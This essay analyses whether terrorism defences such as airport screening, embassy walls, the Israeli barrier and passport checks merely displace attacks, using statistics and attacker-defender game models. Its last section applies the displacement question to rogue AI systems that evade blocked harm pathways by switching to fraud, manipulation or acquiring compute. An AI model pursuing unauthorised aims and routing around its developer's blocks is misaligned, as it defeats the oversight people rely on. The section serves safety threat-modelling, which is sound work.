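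- **Unfinished sections.** Attacks did not rise near sections without a barrier when construction began next to them. In the far south, where Israel had built nothing, the estimated change was slightly negative and not significant.
- **The Palestinian side.** Attackers could reach Israeli settlements in the West Bank without crossing the barrier. Attacks on Israelis there fell by about as much as attacks inside Israel.

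The main exception is the section around Jerusalem. Perry and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations of the quarterly count before construction, so an effect of −1 means a drop equal to one typical swing between quarters. For attacks on the Israeli side, they could estimate effects in four of the six sections:

| Section | Attacks per quarter before construction | Short-run effect | Long-run effect |
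|---|---|---|---|
| Tirat Zvi to Salem | 5.5 | −0.04 | −1.02 |
| Salem to Elkana | 8.3 | −0.89 | −1.64 |
| Ofer to Minharot (Jerusalem) | 60.6 | +0.13 | +3.17 |
| Minharot to Mezadot | 9.5 | −0.37 | +0.18 |

Jerusalem accounted for about two thirds of all attacks on the Israeli side before the barrier was built, though Perry and colleagues treat it as one exception among six sections. Shootings there decreased, while stabbings and petrol bombs increased. The barrier had gaps in this section, and about 250,000 Palestinians lived in and around the city, many of whom could move freely between Jerusalem and the rest of Israel. Guns could be found at checkpoints, but petrol and kitchen knives were available on both sides.

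Perry and colleagues call this adaptation instead of displacement, because they think the people throwing petrol bombs had not organised the earlier suicide bombings. They are probably right, given how much planning a suicide bombing takes, but their data do not identify the attackers. They also quote an Islamic Jihad commander who told interrogators that the barrier had forced him to change targets. The study does not cover attacks from Gaza, so it could not detect a shift from West Bank bombers to Gaza rocket crews.

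How much of the overall decline the barrier caused is less certain. Perry and colleagues estimated its effect with this equation, in which Δ means the change from one quarter to the next:

Δ*attacks*ₜ = b₀ + b₁Δ*started*ₜ₋₁ + b₂Δ*open*ₜ₋₁ + *r*Δ*attacks*ₜ₋₁ + error

*Started* switches from 0 to 1 when construction begins in the second quarter of 2002, and *open* is the share of the planned barrier in operation. They ran the same model for deaths. Since *started* changes only once, b₁ depends almost entirely on a single quarter, the summer of 2002. The estimated effect of starting construction is an immediate drop of 92 attacks and 54 deaths a quarter, before any section was open.

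The long-run estimate for deaths is not believable. Adding b₁ and b₂ gives 185 fewer deaths a quarter once the barrier is complete, but the average before construction was 17. The barrier could have prevented that many only if deaths would otherwise have risen more than tenfold. The direction of the effect may well be right, but the model cannot measure its size.

The summer quarter of 2002 is also hard to interpret. At the end of March, shortly before construction began, the Israeli army launched Operation Defensive Shield and reoccupied most of the main West Bank cities. Soldiers arrested or killed many of the people who organised bombings. This could explain why attacks fell before the barrier opened, and on both sides of it. Perry and colleagues instead attribute the early drop to attackers anticipating the barrier, and the drop on the Palestinian side to a diffusion of benefits.

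They do not mention the operation when discussing rival explanations, but they do give evidence against several others. Police numbers grew by 14 per cent between 2000 and 2009, more slowly than the population. Attacks fell well before the ceasefire of February 2005. The agency's secret records of threats showed little or no decline in specific warnings, which suggests that groups still wanted to attack but were less able to. A barrier or mass arrests would explain this equally well.

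Research on Israel's other measures has produced mixed results. Perry and colleagues cite one study that found more attacks after Israeli retaliation and another that did not confirm this. A third found some effect of retaliation and a separate effect of the barrier. All three relied on press reports, which miss most attacks. In a separate study of Israel, Hsu and McDowall report results that conflict with official claims that force eradicates terrorist threats.

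The differences between sections are the best evidence that the barrier itself mattered, because an army operation across the whole West Bank would not by itself explain why attacks fell near Salem but rose around Jerusalem. Perry and colleagues argue against separating the fence from the patrols, checkpoints and raids it made easier. That is reasonable for judging Israel's policy as a whole, but a government that builds a fence without also sending its army to the other side cannot assume that attacks would fall too.

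## Adding up the harm

An attack count gives a telephoned bomb threat the same weight as the destruction of an airliner. A defence can therefore reduce the number of attacks and still leave people in more danger. Between 1978 and 1979, for example, transnational attacks fell by 18 per cent while deaths from them rose by 60 per cent, according to the State Department figures in Sandler.

The same figures cover the years around the start of universal screening in January 1973:

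| Years compared | Attacks per year | Deaths per year | Wounded per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 and 1973 | −38% | −20% | −49% |
| 1970–1972 and 1973–1975 | −1% | +122% | +93% |
| 1968–1972 and 1973–1977 | +38% | +231% | +130% |

In the middle row, the number of attacks stayed level while deaths more than doubled. Metal detectors may not have caused this, because yearly deaths depend heavily on a few very deadly attacks. But an evaluator who counted only attacks would have missed the increase in deaths.

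Counts also depend on what researchers treat as an incident. Two CIA reports in the Reagan Library's *Hostile Intelligence Threat* folder cover nearly the same period. In the first, from 1980, the agency counted 3,336 international attacks between 1968 and 1979. By the following year it had added new sources and a category for threats, and its count for the same years was 5,955. Average deaths per attack fell from 0.81 in the first report to 0.55 in the second, mostly because the second included so many minor incidents. When one group carried out 40 bombings in one city in one night, the CIA logged 40 incidents and the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, logged one.

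Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, recommend judging policies by the number of fatal attacks. They had found that attacks with casualties follow patterns that can be modeled, whereas attacks without casualties vary largely at random around a trend. Their measure excludes threats and hoaxes but counts a shooting with one death the same as a massacre.

### The formula and the break-even point

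To find out whether a defence helped, an evaluator has to weight each kind of attack by the damage it does:

change in total harm = sum over all modes of (change in number of attacks × average harm per attack)

The main estimates for airport screening are 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, 12 more hostage incidents (kidnappings and barricade missions) and 7 more assassinations. If *h* is the average harm of one attack, the formula gives:

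change in harm = −14 × *h*(hijacking) + 12 × *h*(hostage incident) + 7 × *h*(assassination)

This is a net increase of five attacks a quarter, but total harm still falls if each of the 19 extra attacks does less than 14/19, or about 74 per cent, as much harm as a hijacking. If hijackings fell by only 11 a quarter, as the 1990 study found, the threshold drops to 58 per cent.

The declines in threats and diplomatic incidents matter a good deal in a count of attacks but much less in a total of the harm done, because a threat by itself kills nobody.

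The formula assumes that the defence doesn't change how harmful each kind of attack is. If it does, the evaluator must also multiply the number of attacks of each kind that still happen by the change in their average harm, and add the result to the total. For example, if ten hijackings a year continue and each now kills one more person, the evaluator adds ten deaths a year.

Harm also has to be measured in some unit. Deaths are the easiest to count, but a death count can leave out most of the damage. Sandler notes that the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost about $400 to make and did $550 million of damage. At $3 million per life, a figure the US Department of Transportation has used, that damage equals about 180 deaths.

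### How deadly each kind of attack was

A CIA study of July 1982, summarised in the blog post *Skyjacking* (2011), counted deaths and injuries in 684 hijackings since 1968. It classed 108 of them as terrorist, and 40 of those turned violent. Subtracting the terrorist cases from the total gives figures for the rest, and the CIA's 1981 report gives averages for international attacks of all kinds:

| Kind of attack | Number | Deaths per attack | Injuries per attack |
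|---|---|---|---|
| All hijackings, 1968–1982 | 684 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Terrorist hijackings | 108 | 1.96 | 1.72 |
| Other hijackings | 576 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| All international attacks, 1968–1980 | 6,714 | 0.55 | 1.11 |

These are rough figures. The CIA described its hijacking data as incomplete, and the totals of 500 dead and 400 injured are minimums.

The average international attack killed about 75 per cent as many people as the average hijacking, which is almost exactly the break-even point. But the average for international attacks includes threats, hoaxes and small bombs, so it is a poor guide to how many people kidnappings and assassinations kill.

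Assassination attempts were deadlier. Terrorists attacked 32 American embassy officials outside their embassies and killed 23, or 0.72 per attack. The CIA's figures for 1980 are consistent with this. The CIA counted 107 assassinations and attempts that year. Small-arms assassinations made up over 40 per cent of the year's 213 attacks with casualties, or at least 85, so about four in five assassination attempts killed or injured someone.

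Deaths per hostage incident are the hardest figure to pin down. The CIA reports that bombings and assassinations caused over 65 per cent of all attacks with casualties, and that kidnappings, barricade missions and hijackings each caused only a small share. It is more useful to run the sum backwards and ask how deadly hostage incidents would have to be for screening to have cost lives:

| Kind of hijacking that screening stopped | Deaths avoided per quarter | Deaths from 7 assassinations | Break-even deaths per hostage incident |
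|---|---|---|---|
| Average mix | 10.2 | 5.0 | 0.43 |
| Terrorist only | 27.5 | 5.0 | 1.87 |
| Non-terrorist only | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.16 |

The last row is probably closest to the truth about the hijackings, since so few of the hijackers of American planes were terrorists. In that row, screening caused more deaths than it prevented if the extra hostage incidents killed more than about one person for every six incidents. Black September killed 11 Israeli athletes at Munich. One attack on that scale each year among 48 extra hostage incidents would add 0.23 deaths per incident, enough to turn a net saving of lives into a net loss.

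However, the last row also attributes all 19 extra attacks to screening, even though most of the deterred hijackers were not terrorists and would not have carried out such attacks. If screening caused only a fourth of the 19, it saved lives unless the average hostage incident killed nearly two people. Screening therefore probably reduced deaths, though perhaps by only a few each quarter.

Other kinds of harm are harder to compare. Holding 100 passengers on an airliner for ten hours and holding one hostage for six weeks both come to about 1,000 hours of captivity, but few people would call them equally bad.

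### Whether a defence can make things worse

According to a simple argument, hardening can never increase total harm, however attackers respond. Suppose a group wants to kill as many people as possible, and can kill ten at an airport or eight at a railway station. It chooses the airport. If guards cut the likely toll there to four, the group attacks the station instead and kills eight. The defence has displaced the attack but still saved two lives. The group could always have attacked the station, but had preferred the airport because it could kill more people there.

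The argument also works for a group that divides a budget among several modes. Screening makes hijackings more expensive, so the group could already afford any combination of attacks that it can afford afterwards. If it had chosen the most harmful combination before, its new choice cannot do more harm. By this reasoning, any attacks that replaced the lost hijackings must have done no more harm than the hijackings would have, even if the replacements were more numerous.

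This argument is valid only if attackers want exactly what defenders fear, already know all their options and have fixed resources. It also leaves out the cost of the defence.

Many attackers have aims other than killing. In kidnappings and barricade missions the terrorist usually doesn't wish to kill, according to a text from the Department of State Bulletin, though he may do so early on to make his threats believable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation and the Aircraft Bomb* describes hijackers with hostages as seeking the release of prisoners, ransom and publicity. Such a group may prefer an embassy siege that kills nobody and brings a week of headlines to assassinating an ambassador, which brings only a day of them. If walls rule out the siege, the group turns to assassination, which leaves both the group and the defender worse off.

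Enders and Sandler think something like this happened after 1976, because embassy attacks, which had usually injured nobody, became rarer while assassinations became more common.

The number of extra deaths is uncertain. The CIA's *Terrorist Attacks Against Diplomats* shows that attacks on diplomats of all countries rose from 213 in 1970 to 409 in 1980, and that casualties peaked in 1979 and 1980. But some of the rise was unrelated to the walls around American embassies. In 1980, Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's diplomats, and Armenian groups were attacking Turkish ones.

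The assumption that attackers already know their options is also doubtful. A group whose method works has little reason to look for another until a defence blocks it, and it may then find a deadlier one. Suicide bombing is the obvious candidate because it is more lethal than conventional attacks and needs no escape route, according to a summary of *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*. The truck bombs that hit two US embassies in 1998 may be another example.

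It is hard to prove that security prompted the search in such cases. A bomb killed 168 people at a federal office building in Oklahoma City in 1995, so terrorists could have got the idea without encountering embassy walls. In the study summarised by the University at Albany, Hsu and McDowall found no general rise in attacks on hardened targets that caused casualties.

Attackers can also switch to a less harmful method. By 1979, according to CIA reports in the Reagan Library folder, hijackers had discovered that pilots usually believed them when they claimed to be armed, and few hijackers that year carried weapons. The CIA's count of hijackings, which includes ships and land vehicles, rose from 6 in 1978 to 36 in 1980, but an unarmed hijacker is much less dangerous than one with a gun.

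The resources a group devotes to attacks may not be fixed either. In Enders and Sandler's 2001 model, a group divides its resources between terrorism and legal activities such as propaganda. If a government's action makes violence more valuable as a protest, the group moves resources from legal activities into attacks. Their example is a retaliatory raid, and attacks did rise briefly after the American raid on Libya in 1986.

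But raids are offensive measures, and a defensive measure such as a metal detector is unlikely to provoke anyone. The closest case involving tighter security is the higher share of fatal attacks on US targets abroad after September 2001. Hsu and colleagues interpret this as a backlash, though war may explain much of it.

### Rare catastrophes

Sandler's table lists about 14,400 transnational attacks from 1968 to 2001, with 13,700 deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people, more than a fifth of that death toll.

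Adding the four hijackings of September 11, 2001, to the 684 in the CIA's study raises the average number of deaths per hijacking from 0.73 to about 5.1. At that average, 14 fewer hijackings a quarter would save about 71 lives instead of ten, and screening would look like a great success.

Screening had reduced the number of ordinary hijackings, but it did not stop the worst ones, in 2001. The 2001 hijackers also faced little resistance on three of the four planes. Earlier hijackings had mostly ended peacefully and caused little harm on average, so airlines had taught crews to cooperate and get the plane on the ground for negotiations. This policy made the 2001 hijackings easier to carry out.

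An evaluator should therefore estimate typical harm and catastrophic harm separately. If screening prevents 14 non-terrorist hijackings a quarter, it saves about 28 lives a year. A defence that raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 3,000 people by one percentage point causes 30 deaths a year on average, which cancels that benefit. An evaluator could not detect such a change from any time series, since the 34 years in Sandler's table contain only one attack of that size.

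Smaller catastrophes can also kill more people than screening saves in years. In June 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India jet and killed 329 people, according to OODA Loop's *Patterns of Global Terrorism 1985*, a repost of an American government report. At 28 lives a year, screening would need almost 12 years to save as many. The comparison doesn't imply that the bombers would otherwise have hijacked the plane, but if screening had caused even one switch from hijacking to a bombing this deadly in a decade, it would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

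### Are attacks becoming deadlier?

Enders and Sandler (2000) found that transnational attacks were 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone in the years after the Cold War than before. Hardening targets would produce this kind of change if it prevented milder attacks or drove terrorists to crueller methods.

Some contemporary evidence supports that explanation. According to the American report for 1985, terrorists increasingly turned to businesses and accessible public targets as security at official and military sites improved, and a record number of bystanders were among the victims. But the report covers only one year, well before the period in which Enders and Sandler found the increase. Airports had installed detectors and embassies had begun to build stronger defences in the 1970s, so a delay of more than a decade would need explaining.

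Sandler instead argues that religious groups were replacing left-wing ones and were more willing to kill ordinary people, because they regarded a whole nation as the enemy and were not trying to win over an outside public. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits hardening. Religious groups made up 11 of the 48 active groups in 1992 and 25 of 58 in 1995, according to figures that Enders and Sandler cite. Hardening may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

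A higher chance of casualties also does not mean more deaths. The State Department's yearly totals allow a rough check:

| Transnational terrorism | 1980–1989 | 1992–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 543 | 361 |
| Deaths per year | 439 | 288 |
| Deaths per attack | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Wounded per year | 1,159 | 2,197 |

Terrorism killed about a third fewer people per year than in the 1980s, although attacks were more likely to hurt someone. Deaths per attack hardly changed. The number of wounded almost doubled, but 1995 and 1998, the year of the embassy bombings, account for over 60 per cent of the later period's total.

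### What the defence itself costs

A defence can reduce the harm from attacks and still be a bad choice, because the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, examined two measures that the United States expanded or introduced after 2001, air marshals and hardened cockpit doors. They used this formula:

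cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (yearly deaths without the new measures × share of the risk removed)

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without any new security, an attack like the one on 11 September would happen once every ten years, killing about 300 people a year on average. They credited better intelligence and airport checks with removing half of this risk, and divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, air marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew, so that each removes 16.67 per cent. But marshals can act only on flights they are aboard, which they put at 10 per cent of flights, so the marshals' share falls to 1.67 per cent.

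| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Range under other assumptions | $400,000 to $2 million | $90 million to $450 million |

American regulators usually accept a cost of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Hardened cockpit doors meet that standard, but air marshals don't. Even if marshals stopped every attack on the flights they were aboard and no other security measure worked, each life saved would cost $30 million. None of the 59 arrests they made between 2001 and early 2007 was related to terrorism, although arrests don't measure how many hijackers they deterred.

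The least certain assumption is that there would be one attack every ten years. Stewart and Mueller point out that excluding 2001 as a freak event would reduce expected deaths almost to zero, and they include it to be cautious. The conclusion holds under very different assumptions. At $10 million per life, the doors are worthwhile if such an attack would otherwise happen at least once in 125 years, while the marshals are worthwhile only if there would otherwise be almost two a year.

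Stewart and Mueller count only lives, arguing that rich economies recover quickly from terrorism. Including economic losses would strengthen the case for the marshals, but probably not enough. If there were one attack every ten years, each attack would have to do about $540 billion of damage for the marshals to pay for themselves.

Airport screening in the 1970s also looks expensive by this standard. Landes's cost of $3.24 million to $4.74 million per hijacking deterred is about $4 million to $9 million per life saved, if each hijacking would have killed between 0.5 and 0.73 people. Prices roughly quadrupled between 1974 and 2007, so this is about $19 million to $40 million in the dollars used in Stewart and Mueller's study. That exceeds their standard even without counting any deaths from kidnappings and assassinations that screening may have caused. The comparison leaves out the fear and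 lost time of passengers who survived a hijacking, and the queues at the airport.

Stewart and Mueller do not allow for switching. They consider only exact repeats of the 2001 attacks and set aside bombs and missiles, which neither the doors nor the marshals are well suited to stop. Terrorists who cannot reach the cockpit might blow up the plane instead, and those deaths would reduce the number of lives saved. The marshals exceed $10 million per life saved even if nobody switches. The doors save 50 lives a year and need to save only four to stay within that limit, so they would still pass if other attacks killed 46 people a year.

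## Choosing defences when attackers can switch

Protecting one target changes the danger to the others, so a government has to choose all its defences together. Game theorists model this choice as a contest in which the defender divides a fixed budget among its targets, and the attacker then looks at the defences and strikes wherever it expects to gain most.

### Dividing a budget between two targets

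Suppose an attack on an airport would do 10 units of harm and an attack on a harbour would do 6. A defence of strength *d* prevents a share *d* of the harm:

expected loss = value of the target × (1 − *d*)

The defender has 0.6 units of defence to share, and the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible.

| Defence at airport | Defence at harbour | Loss if airport attacked | Loss if harbour attacked | Actual loss |
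|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 7 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.475 | 0.125 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

If the defender puts everything into the airport, the attacker moves to the harbour and the loss is 6. A defender who ignored switching would have expected a loss of 4. Displacement therefore cuts the benefit of the defence from 6 units to 4. The best split makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker and raises the benefit to 4.75.

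To find that split, the defender first puts 0.4 units into the airport, because the attacker will prefer it to the harbour until the expected loss at the airport falls to 6. Each 0.1 of those units prevents 1 unit of harm. After that, the defender has to improve both targets at once, so each 0.1 of the remaining 0.2 units prevents only 0.375 units of harm. A defender with less than 0.4 units should leave the harbour undefended.

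The same calculations apply to attack modes. Summarising research with two colleagues, Bier (2005) notes in *Choosing What to Protect* that the alternatives in such a model can be different types of attack on one city, such as nuclear and biological. Hijacking and kidnapping could likewise replace the airport and the harbour in the calculations.

### When attackers and defenders value targets differently

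Now suppose the harbour has a famous monument, so that an attack there is worth 12 to the attacker but still causes the defender a loss of only 6. With no defences, the attacker strikes the harbour and the loss is 6. If the defender puts all 0.6 units there, the attacker can gain only 4.8 at the harbour, so it strikes the airport instead and the loss rises to 10. The argument that hardening can never increase harm fails here because the attacker and the defender value the targets differently.

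Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, found that the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even when the two sides value the targets differently. If several targets are then equally attractive, the attacker strikes the one where the defender loses least. In the example, the defender puts about 0.24 units at the airport and 0.36 at the harbour. Either attack is then worth 7.64 to the attacker, who strikes the harbour, and the defender loses 3.82. A real government would leave the harbour slightly weaker than this, to avoid relying on how the attacker breaks the tie.

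Any further protection at the harbour, even if it were free, would send the attacker to the airport and double the loss to 7.64. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found the same effect in a more general model, where the defender does not know the attacker's preferences. The defender is sometimes better off leaving a target undefended, and sometimes prefers not to make a target safer even if doing so would be free. Bier adds that occasional small attacks can therefore be a sign of a successful defence.

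A government that is unsure of the attacker's aims has reason to choose the cautious split of 0.475 and 0.125. An attack on either target then does the same harm, so the loss is at most 5.25 whatever the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker values the harbour at either 6 or 12. The government should give up this split only if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the value is 12.

If the two figures are equally likely, intelligence that shows which is right before the government divides its budget reduces the expected loss from 5.25 to about 4.53. The government would need a budget almost a third larger to achieve the same reduction with defences alone.

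### Too many targets to defend

Defending individual targets works less well when attackers have many similar ones to choose from. If the country has ten harbours instead of one, each worth 6, and the attacker again wants only to do harm, the best split gives a loss of 5.89. Nearly all the benefit comes from making the airport no more attractive than a harbour.

Bier finds that a defender who can choose how much to spend should protect none of the targets if they look identical to the defender and there are more than a certain number of them. With *N* such targets, the chance of an attack on any one of them is 1/*N*, but the cost of protecting each stays about the same as *N* grows. Bier also imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those with more than 100 storeys. If attackers moved to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the protected buildings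 would benefit but the public would gain very little.

American security grants did not follow this logic. In the early 2000s Congress guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of one large grant programme, and states shared about 40 per cent of the money without regard to risk. A separate programme for the most threatened cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Bier argues that spending too much on unlikely targets wastes money and may also deflect attacks towards more valuable targets.

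Allocating money by risk does not account for attackers switching if the risk estimates are fixed. *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) found that the Department of Homeland Security's approach did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could therefore seriously misallocate money.

Some recent planning models have the same limitation. Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, choose among 52 projects to protect Iowa from 16 hazards. Each hazard starts with a fixed yearly probability, such as 2.4 per cent for a bomb attack, and projects can lower these probabilities but never raise them. The model would therefore miss any increase in other kinds of attack that a measure against bombs could cause. The assumption is reasonable for natural hazards, since a flood wall does not make a tornado more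 likely.

Planning for several attack modes together should help. Zhang and Zhuang (2019), in *Modeling a Multi-target Attacker-defender Game with Multiple Attack Types*, estimated that it leads to lower expected losses than either planning for one type or the actual grants to cities. The comparison with the grants is weak evidence because an allocation designed to minimise losses in a model will look better in that model than one chosen for other reasons.

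### How far attackers really adapt

All these results depend on the attacker being informed and adaptive. The standard model assumes that the attacker can see every defence, judge how well it works and switch to any other target without extra cost. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, describe the assumption that terrorists are strategic as a limitation and also model attackers who are only partly strategic.

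In the original example, an attacker who always strikes the airport does 4 units of harm if the government has put all its defences there, compared with 5.25 under the best split. If the chance of facing such an attacker is above 37.5 per cent, the government should put all its defences at the airport.

This supports the decision in 1973 to concentrate on preventing hijackings, since few hijackers of American planes were likely to switch to another kind of attack. A government facing an established terrorist group has much more reason to spread its protection across different kinds of attack.

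Al Aziz, He and Zhuang (2020), in *An Attacker–defender Resource Allocation Game with Substitution and Complementary Effects*, studied how defensive resources work together. They use "substitution" to mean that one defensive resource can replace another, not that attackers switch modes. For example, an extra guard may add little at a gate that already has a good detector. They found significant substitution between staff and equipment, and higher losses for a defender who ignores such effects.

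They also found that, surprisingly, the defender can lose even more if only the attacker is mistaken about how well the resources work together. This can happen when the two sides have different aims. In the monument example, an attacker who slightly overrated the harbour's defences would strike the airport and double the defender's loss.

### Hiding or announcing the defences

Bier and colleagues found that a defender does better to make its defences public. An attacker who cannot see that an airport is well protected will not be deterred by the protection into choosing another target. Bier notes that a defender who has spent badly may still prefer secrecy, because announcing the defences would show attackers which valuable targets are weak.

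The advice to announce defences assumes that the government can divide them as finely as it likes. Suppose instead that it has one team of guards, which can protect only one place at a time and prevents 60 per cent of the harm there. If the team always guards the airport, the attacker strikes the harbour and the loss is 6. If it guards the airport on a randomly chosen 79 per cent of days and the harbour on the rest, the expected loss is 5.25 whichever place the attacker strikes, the same as with the best split. The government can announce the percentages but must hide the daily schedule, or the attacker will wait for a day when the airport has no guards.

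There are too few air marshals to cover every flight. Bier suggests that if the government could afford one on every flight, it might be better to have them visibly armed.

Keeping defences secret can also help if attackers do not know which targets are valuable, because they may infer this from the defences they see. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes a related dilemma for a defender who knows more than the attacker about how vulnerable each site is. Extra protection for a weak site makes an attack there less damaging, but it may also reveal the weakness.

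Governments tend to favour visible defences for a different, political reason. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita in which voters can see only some counterterrorism spending. In the model, a government that wants to be re-elected spends too much on visible measures, such as guards and barriers, and too little on hidden ones, such as intelligence.

### Cutting the attackers' money, people and havens

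Measures that reduce a group's resources have an advantage when there are many targets, because they lower the risk to all of them at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses how a defender divides spending between protecting individual sites and border defence, intelligence or operations against the group.

Suppose arrests make the group 20 per cent less likely to be able to attack at all. With one airport and one harbour, the loss under the best split falls from 5.25 to 4.2. The government would need 0.28 more units of defence to achieve the same reduction. With ten harbours, the loss falls from 5.89 to 4.71, and matching that through defence would take more than four times the original budget.

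Existing defences can also become more effective if the government raises the minimum value at which the attacker thinks an attack worthwhile. Bier adds this minimum to the model. If it is 5 in the original example, the best split fails to deter the attacker and the loss is still 5.25. If the government raises the minimum to 5.5, the same split prevents any attack. Putting everything into the airport would not prevent one, because the harbour would still be worth 6. If the minimum is above 10, the government needs no defences. Bier compares this to allied countries, which spend little on protection against each other.

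Attacking a group's resources may work especially well if the group is weak. In a model by Hausken and Zhuang (2011), when a group has few resources, the government attacks them hard enough to deter the group and spends nothing on defence.

The best direct evidence concerns border checks, which can lead to the arrest of a terrorist whatever kind of attack he is planning. In 2005 INTERPOL, the international police organisation, introduced two systems, MIND and FIND, that let border officers check every passport within seconds against its databases of suspected terrorists and lost or stolen documents. Before that, an officer had to leave his post to type in the passport number, and usually did so only if a traveller looked suspicious.

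Gardeazabal and Sandler (2013), in *INTERPOL's MIND/FIND network in curbing transnational terrorism*, compared countries that made at least 1,000 searches a year with countries that did not. They estimated that users had 0.79 fewer transnational attacks per 100 million people in 2008 than they would otherwise have had, a fall of 39 per cent. For a country the size of France, that is about half an attack a year. Using other models, they estimated reductions for 2008 of between 0.29 and 0.92 attacks per 100 million people. Only 19 countries made enough searches that year to count as users, and governments chose whether to join, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

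Deflection could also make the checks look more effective than they are. Suppose two similar countries have ten attacks each. One starts checking passports, and two of its attacks move to the other. It now has eight attacks and the other has 12, so the checks appear to have cut terrorism by a third, although the total is still 20. Gardeazabal and Sandler acknowledge this problem, but they also point to an effect that would make the checks look too weak. Travellers often change planes at large hubs, so checks in Paris or Frankfurt can protect countries that don't use the system. The estimated benefit shrank from 0.79 attacks in 2008 to 0.43 in 2011 as more countries joined, which we would expect if non-users were benefiting too. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

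The checks may be worthwhile even if their true benefit is small. INTERPOL spent less than 14 million euros on counterterrorism in 2011, while the United States spent about $37 billion on defensive measures against terrorism. The INTERPOL figure excludes what each country paid to connect its borders. But the checks cannot catch people who are not in the databases, and Gardeazabal and Sandler warn that terrorists who cannot travel may attack at home instead.

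Cutting off terrorist groups' money can also lead them to switch attack modes. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that after September 2001, as governments cracked down on money laundering, some groups paid for their campaigns by taking hostages. The crackdown was meant to reduce every attack mode, but it may have encouraged hostage-taking.

Havens are harder to remove because they are usually in other countries. A government can pay the host country to act against the group, but the host's citizens may then see their leaders as agents of a foreign power. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler warn that this could help bring a hostile government to power and lead to more terrorism.

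Force can also provoke retaliation. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya, which it blamed for a bomb at a West Berlin discotheque that had killed and injured American service personnel. The aircraft took off from British bases. Attacks on American and British interests then surged, and the surge took about a year to fade. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler regard it as a backlash, which would mean the raid caused extra attacks instead of only bringing forward planned ones.

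The raid mainly punished a government that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism, so it provides little evidence about the effects of arrests or financial controls. But it shows that attacking terrorists' supporters does not necessarily reduce terrorism. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler also summarise a model by Daniel Jacobson and Edward Kaplan in which killing terrorists reduces attacks at first but brings in recruits for later ones, so a government may do better to hold back.

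### When countries deflect attacks onto each other

A defence that moves an attack abroad is a success for the country that paid for it. But if every country buys such defences, they can all end up worse off. Suppose two countries each have one target worth 10, and each can buy a defence that costs 2 and prevents 20 per cent of the harm from an attack. The attacker strikes the less protected target, or chooses at random if both are equally protected.

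| Who buys the defence | Country A's loss, including cost | Country B's loss, including cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Only B | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A and B are each better off buying the defence, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy it and lose 6 each, though they would have lost only 5 each if neither had bought it. Together they spend 4 to prevent 2 units of harm.

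Bandyopadhyay and Sandler find the same pattern in their two-country model. When one country deflects attacks to the other, the other has a reason to spend more as well, at least if the countries are fairly similar. Bier calls the result a "security race". It can also happen between neighbouring towns or agencies within a country. For example, safer post offices may have moved some of the risk to private delivery firms.

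Countries tend to spend too little on measures against a group's resources, even though they may spend too much on deflecting attacks. Suppose an operation costing 3 would make any attack 40 per cent less likely. If neither country has bought the defence, the operation saves each of them 2, or 4 in total, so it is worth doing. But neither will pay 3 to save 2, and each would prefer the other to act. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, one country may carry out all the operations while the other contributes nothing.

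A single government responsible for both targets would avoid these mistakes because it would count the harm in both places. Separate countries would have to agree to limit their defences and share the cost of joint operations, but Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that governments are reluctant to coordinate their security policies. Bier suggests that insurers could play a similar role for private buildings. A company that insures many buildings has less reason than a single owner to pay for protection that merely shifts the attack to another building.

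## Does blocking one rogue AI pathway only redirect effort?

A *rogue AI system* is one that pursues ends its operators did not authorise and would stop it from pursuing if they could. A *pathway* is a way such a system, or a person misusing AI, could cause serious harm. If a rogue system can easily move from one pathway to another, a developer who blocks cyberattacks may face fraud or blackmail instead and be no safer.

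The argument needs four premises:

1. The system has a lasting aim.
2. It has several pathways to that aim, such as cyberattack, manipulating people, or acquiring money or computing power.
3. It can tell which pathways its developer has blocked.
4. It loses little by switching.

An aim here is just a tendency to keep acting towards the same outcome, whether or not the system wants anything in a deeper sense. If any premise fails, blocking a pathway should prevent at least some harm. The evidence for the premises is much better when people misuse AI than when AI systems act on their own.

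### People who misuse AI

People who misuse AI have their own aims, and they notice when a model refuses a request or a company closes their account. How much they lose by moving to a less guarded model is uncertain. They may carry out the same attack with a different tool, which is more like a hijacker boarding at an airport without metal detectors than a hijacker switching to kidnapping.

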